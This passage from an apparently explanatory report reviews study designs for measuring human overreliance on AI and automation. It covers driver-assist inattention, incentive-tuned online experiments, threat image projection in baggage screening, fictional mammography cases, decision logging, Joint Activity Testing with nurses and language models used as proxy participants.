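It is harder to say whether the danger *reduced* overreliance, because none of these studies had a comparison group with nothing at stake. Danger may well have made people more careful at first. Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in their first two weeks, as we would expect if they were nervous about letting a car steer. But a crash was just as deadly in week 4 as in week 1, so if those drivers did relax, it was presumably because they came to think a crash was less likely.

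Simulator studies may overstate inattention because they involve no danger, but they could also understate it because they are short. People may be more careful with unfamiliar automation than they would be after a month of commuting with it. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, and the second could be larger for drivers who use the automation every day.

A month may also be too short. Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether their drivers' habits had settled by week 4, when first-stage reminders were slightly more frequent than in week 3. The drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car while learning to use Autopilot, so their behavior in the first month may be a poor guide to their behavior in the second year.

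## Study designs that keep real consequences

Cameras in private cars record people in real danger, but researchers can't choose when the automation will fail. They can in an online experiment, where the failures harm nobody. Several designs fall between these two. Some make the payoffs of an online task more like those of a job, and others give researchers some experimental control in the job itself.

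### Matching effort and pay to the job

The cheapest improvement is to set the pay in an online experiment deliberately. After reviewing how researchers pay crowdworkers, Kaur and colleagues proposed the Incentive-Tuning Framework, which has five steps:

1. Decide what the incentive is for.
2. Set a fair base pay.
3. Design the bonus, including its size, what it rewards and how performance converts into money.
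4. Ask participants how they experienced the pay.
5. Consider whether the scheme worked and whether it had side effects.

One of Kaur and colleagues' worked examples is a trip-planning study that paid participants £8 an hour plus 20p for each right answer. Suppose researchers want these participants to face the same trade-off as radiologists deciding whether to recheck an AI's reading. Kaur and colleagues don't attempt this, and the numbers below are invented, except for the original pay.

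The purpose (step 1) is to reproduce the ratio of effort to stakes in the acceptance threshold, λ/(γ + β), which is the gain in accuracy at which the effort becomes worth making. If radiologists will recheck a scan to raise the chance of a right answer by five percentage points, but not by less, their ratio is 0.05. Researchers could estimate it by offering radiologists such choices or observing which scans they recheck.

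The base pay (step 2) can stay at £8 per hour of expected time. Participants who take longer than expected earn nothing extra, so if they value their time at that rate, each additional minute costs them about 13p.

For the bonus (step 3), suppose that checking the AI's answer takes one minute. With 20p at stake, the ratio is 0.67, so checking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by 67 percentage points. For a ratio of 0.05, a right answer would have to be worth £2.67 more than a wrong one. Researchers could also make checking quicker. If participants gained 50p for a right answer and lost 50p for a wrong one, a check of about 22 seconds would give a ratio of 0.05. With 200 people who each plan ten trips and get 80% right, the bonuses would cost £600 in this version and about £4,300 in the version that pays £2.67 per right answer.

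The bonus should reward right answers however participants reach them. Kaur and colleagues considered a higher reward for being right when the AI is wrong, but decided against it in their study because it would encourage the behaviour they wanted to measure. They also warn that heavy penalties may discourage people from taking part.

Afterwards (steps 4 and 5), the researchers would ask participants whether checking felt worth the trouble, and compare how often they checked with how often radiologists do. If participants checked much more, they might have enjoyed the task, which would make checking less of a burden than one would expect from the time they spent on it.

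The framework covers only money, so even a perfect match would leave out accountability and harm to others. Kaur and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't establish how much a scheme designed this way would change behaviour.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports can test security screeners on real bags without letting a weapon through. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners don't know which images have been altered. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without it. Otherwise, the bag gets a further search. The system records each fictional threat as a hit or a miss.

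Screeners' performance has consequences for them too. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that, under EU rules, screeners who find too few of the fictional threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. At the airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the fictional threats.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. Threat image projection software inserted the threats into images of 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had a little under 50% higher odds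 of passing a covert test.

But screeners passed only 79% of the covert tests, lower than their hit rate for fictional threats, perhaps partly because some fictional threats look odd. Screeners in the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues judged 34% of the images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay in full view on top of a small purse. The system therefore seems better for identifying good screeners than for estimating how many real bombs they would find.

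It can also detect small effects of working conditions. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) compared 642,035 decisions by 1,482 screeners who worked both at a noisy checkpoint and in a quiet room elsewhere. The screeners missed 13.07% of the fictional threats at the checkpoint and about 1.1 percentage points fewer in the quiet room. An experiment with a few dozen volunteers would have had almost no chance of detecting such a small difference. However, the system didn't record false alarms on ordinary bags, so the screeners may just have been more willing to report a threat when no passengers were queuing in front of them, rather than better at finding one.

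Inserting threats also changes the screeners' work. Threats inserted in one bag in 35 are far more common than real bombs, and the system tells screeners what they missed, which they normally don't find out. Airports want both changes because people tend to overlook rare targets, but as a result the hit rates don't show how screeners would perform without the system.

### Fictional patients

Radiology could do something similar, and Evans and colleagues came close when they slipped test mammograms into a hospital's normal work. They had to create false identities with suitable histories and keep the cases out of the official reports. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but they learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. Evans and colleagues call the process challenging, though they think a hospital could turn it into a routine audit.

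The small number of test cases is another obstacle. Each radiologist saw about eight in nine months. Buser and colleagues found that comparing individual screeners with even modest reliability took about 100 fictional threats per screener. If the same number applied to mammograms, a radiologist would need more than nine years to see enough test cases. Measuring a whole department's average would require far fewer cases per person.

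Such studies are rare in any safety-critical job. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies on how attention declines during monitoring, but only four took place in real work. Two of these mixed simulated targets into live work, one in air traffic surveillance and one in baggage screening.

Researchers could attach wrong AI advice to fictional patients. This would let them control the AI's errors while the radiologists still believed that a patient depended on their judgment. The errors would have to be rare, or the radiologists would learn to distrust the AI's advice on real patients too.

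Giving wrong advice about a living patient is much harder to justify. If researchers hid the AI's marks for 100 women with cancers like those in the British reader study by Taib and colleagues, about 32 more of them might go home undiagnosed. The researchers would know of this risk in advance, the women would gain nothing from it, and the radiologists' consent couldn't replace the women's.

At a minimum, such a study would need a safeguard that catches the error before it affects anyone's care. The software could reveal the AI's true result before the radiologist signs the report, and a colleague who hadn't seen the false advice could reread the images. But radiologists who knew about the safeguard would know that their mistakes no longer mattered much, which would remove the stakes the study was meant to keep.

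Fictional patients avoid this problem, but they don't suit every job. A sonographer makes ultrasound images by scanning someone in the room, so a stored case can't pass for a new patient. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning. Driving has no safe equivalent to fictional patients either, because if researchers planted a steering error on a public road, it could cause a crash.

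### Logging judgments before and after the AI

Hospitals can also study the errors an AI makes in routine use. A hospital about to introduce an AI can choose at random which radiologists or cases get it first. A group of hospitals can introduce it at one site after another in random order, and compare the sites that have it with those still waiting. This is fairer than comparing one site before and after the change, because new scanners or staff might also affect the results.

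Calculating RAIR and RSR requires a log of each decision, not just the totals that screening trials report.

| Logged field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Case, radiologist and date | Connects the other fields and shows changes with experience |
| Randomly assigned group | Allows a comparison with radiologists working without AI |
| First judgment, locked before the AI's result appears | Shows whether the radiologist was right unaided |
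| AI's result, software version and time of display | Shows whether the AI was right and when the radiologist saw its answer |
| Final judgment | Shows whether the radiologist switched |
| True diagnosis and its date | Determines who was right |

The true diagnosis can take years to emerge. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women* covers 901,133 Dutch screening examinations. Reviewers judged that radiologists had missed 345 cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings and 992 found only at a later screening. A study that ended follow-up before the next screening would wrongly count about three-quarters of these missed cancers as correct "normal" readings.

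Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 700 have cancer (these numbers are also invented). The AI flags 500 of the cancers, including 120 that radiologists had missed in their first judgment. After seeing the AI's result, the radiologists recall 90 of these 120 women, so their RAIR for cancers is 75%. The AI misses the other 200 cancers, but radiologists had found 80 of them. They keep their first judgment in 56 of these 80 cases, so their RSR is 70%. Even with 100,000 women screened, the 95% interval for the RSR runs from about 59% to 79%.

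The ratios should be separate for women with and without cancer, because a combined ratio can hide how often radiologists abandon cancers they had found. Suppose the AI also raises false alarms for 3,800 healthy women whom radiologists had cleared, and they still clear 3,040 of them, or 80%. The RSR for all women is then 80%. If radiologists had instead abandoned all 80 cancers that the AI missed, the combined RSR would still be 78%.

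Adding more cancers to the sample can still leave few AI misses to study. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports an experiment with 1,760 paired judgments by a first and a second reader. Of the 220 women whose mammograms they read, 85 had cancer. The AI missed only eight of their 95 cancers, so the experiment can show little about how readers respond to such misses.

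A log alone can also misstate how well radiologists perform unaided, because those who know that an AI will help them may look less carefully the first time. Researchers can detect this by comparing first judgments between the groups with and without AI. They could also ask the group without AI to take a second look, because some people change their minds without any advice.

The main drawback of logging is that it changes the work. Committing to a first judgment takes time and may itself protect radiologists from the AI's errors, so the results might not apply to a hospital where the AI's marks appear immediately. It could also make radiologists more reluctant to change their minds, since the file would show that they had suspected a cancer and then dismissed it.

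This design can't measure RAIR or RSR for drivers because they make no first judgment. But a carmaker could introduce a new attention reminder in randomly chosen cars first, then compare how long drivers with and without it look away and how often they crash.

### When the AI is right and when it misleads

In ordinary use, a good AI's worst errors may be too rare to study. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore test people on cases chosen to cover strong, mediocre and poor AI performance, a method they call Joint Activity Testing. They describe one such test in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

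The participants, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI, a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, the patient's data with the AI's annotations, or both the prediction and the annotations. Good performance meant more concern for emergency patients and less for the others.

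Compared with working without AI, participants did 53–67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96–120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

A fall of more than 100% makes sense if the percentages refer to the gap in concern between emergency and non-emergency patients, as the article's description suggests. Suppose participants without AI rated their concern at 7 for emergency patients and 4 for non-emergency patients, a gap of three points. An improvement of 60% would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A fall of 120% would reverse it, leaving participants slightly more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

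An average would hide this. If every prediction were either very good or very misleading, and each kind had an effect in the middle of its reported range, the AI would appear helpful on average even if it misled participants in a third of cases. Morey and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well and cases where it fails.

No real patients were at risk, and about 97% of participants were students. The test is therefore low-stakes, though its task is more realistic than judging hotel reviews. It can show which AI errors are most dangerous if they occur, but not how often they occur or whether a nurse responsible for a patient would catch them. The method also requires expertise and is slower and more expensive than testing the AI alone.

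### Language models in place of people

Human participants are expensive, so some researchers have used language models in their place. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared such models with 50 people from an earlier experiment. Those people had read only the beginning of an AI's answer, which sounded certain, fairly sure or unsure, and then chose whether to use the full answer or look up the information themselves. The questions came from five subjects, including mathematics and law.

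Of four models tested, Mistral Small came closest to people's reliance rates, but it still differed from them by an average of 22.5 percentage points. A repeat of the human experiment would be expected to differ by about 2.5 points. When an answer sounded certain, people relied on it 83–90% of the time, depending on the subject, while Mistral Small did so 33–53% of the time. The rates were much closer when the answer sounded unsure, at 6–15% for people and 7–15% for Mistral Small.

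The models were also poor at predicting how reliance varied between subjects. Mistral Small's average error was 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming that the subject made no difference and an expected 3.5 for repeating the study with people. Giving models varied personalities didn't solve the problem. With one smaller model, it brought the overall rates closer to people's but made the differences between subjects less accurate.

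Wang and Hu conclude that the models they tested can't replace measuring reliance in people. They used open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better. But even a perfect match with the human data would show only that a model can imitate people with little at stake. Before using a model to predict what radiologists do with real patients, researchers would have to check it against data on that behavior, which they don't have.

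### Choosing a design

| Design | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic task with matched pay | How people weigh effort against a known payoff | Effects of harm to others, danger and accountability |
| Test cases in real work | How often professionals miss such cases on the job, and whether a change in conditions affects this | Performance without test cases, and often false alarms |
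| Randomized introduction with logs | How much the AI changes decisions and outcomes at the sites studied | Responses to very rare errors |
| Tests across AI performance | Which AI errors mislead people most | How often those errors happen, and what people do when a patient is at risk |
| Language models as participants | None yet about human reliance | Whether stronger models would do better |
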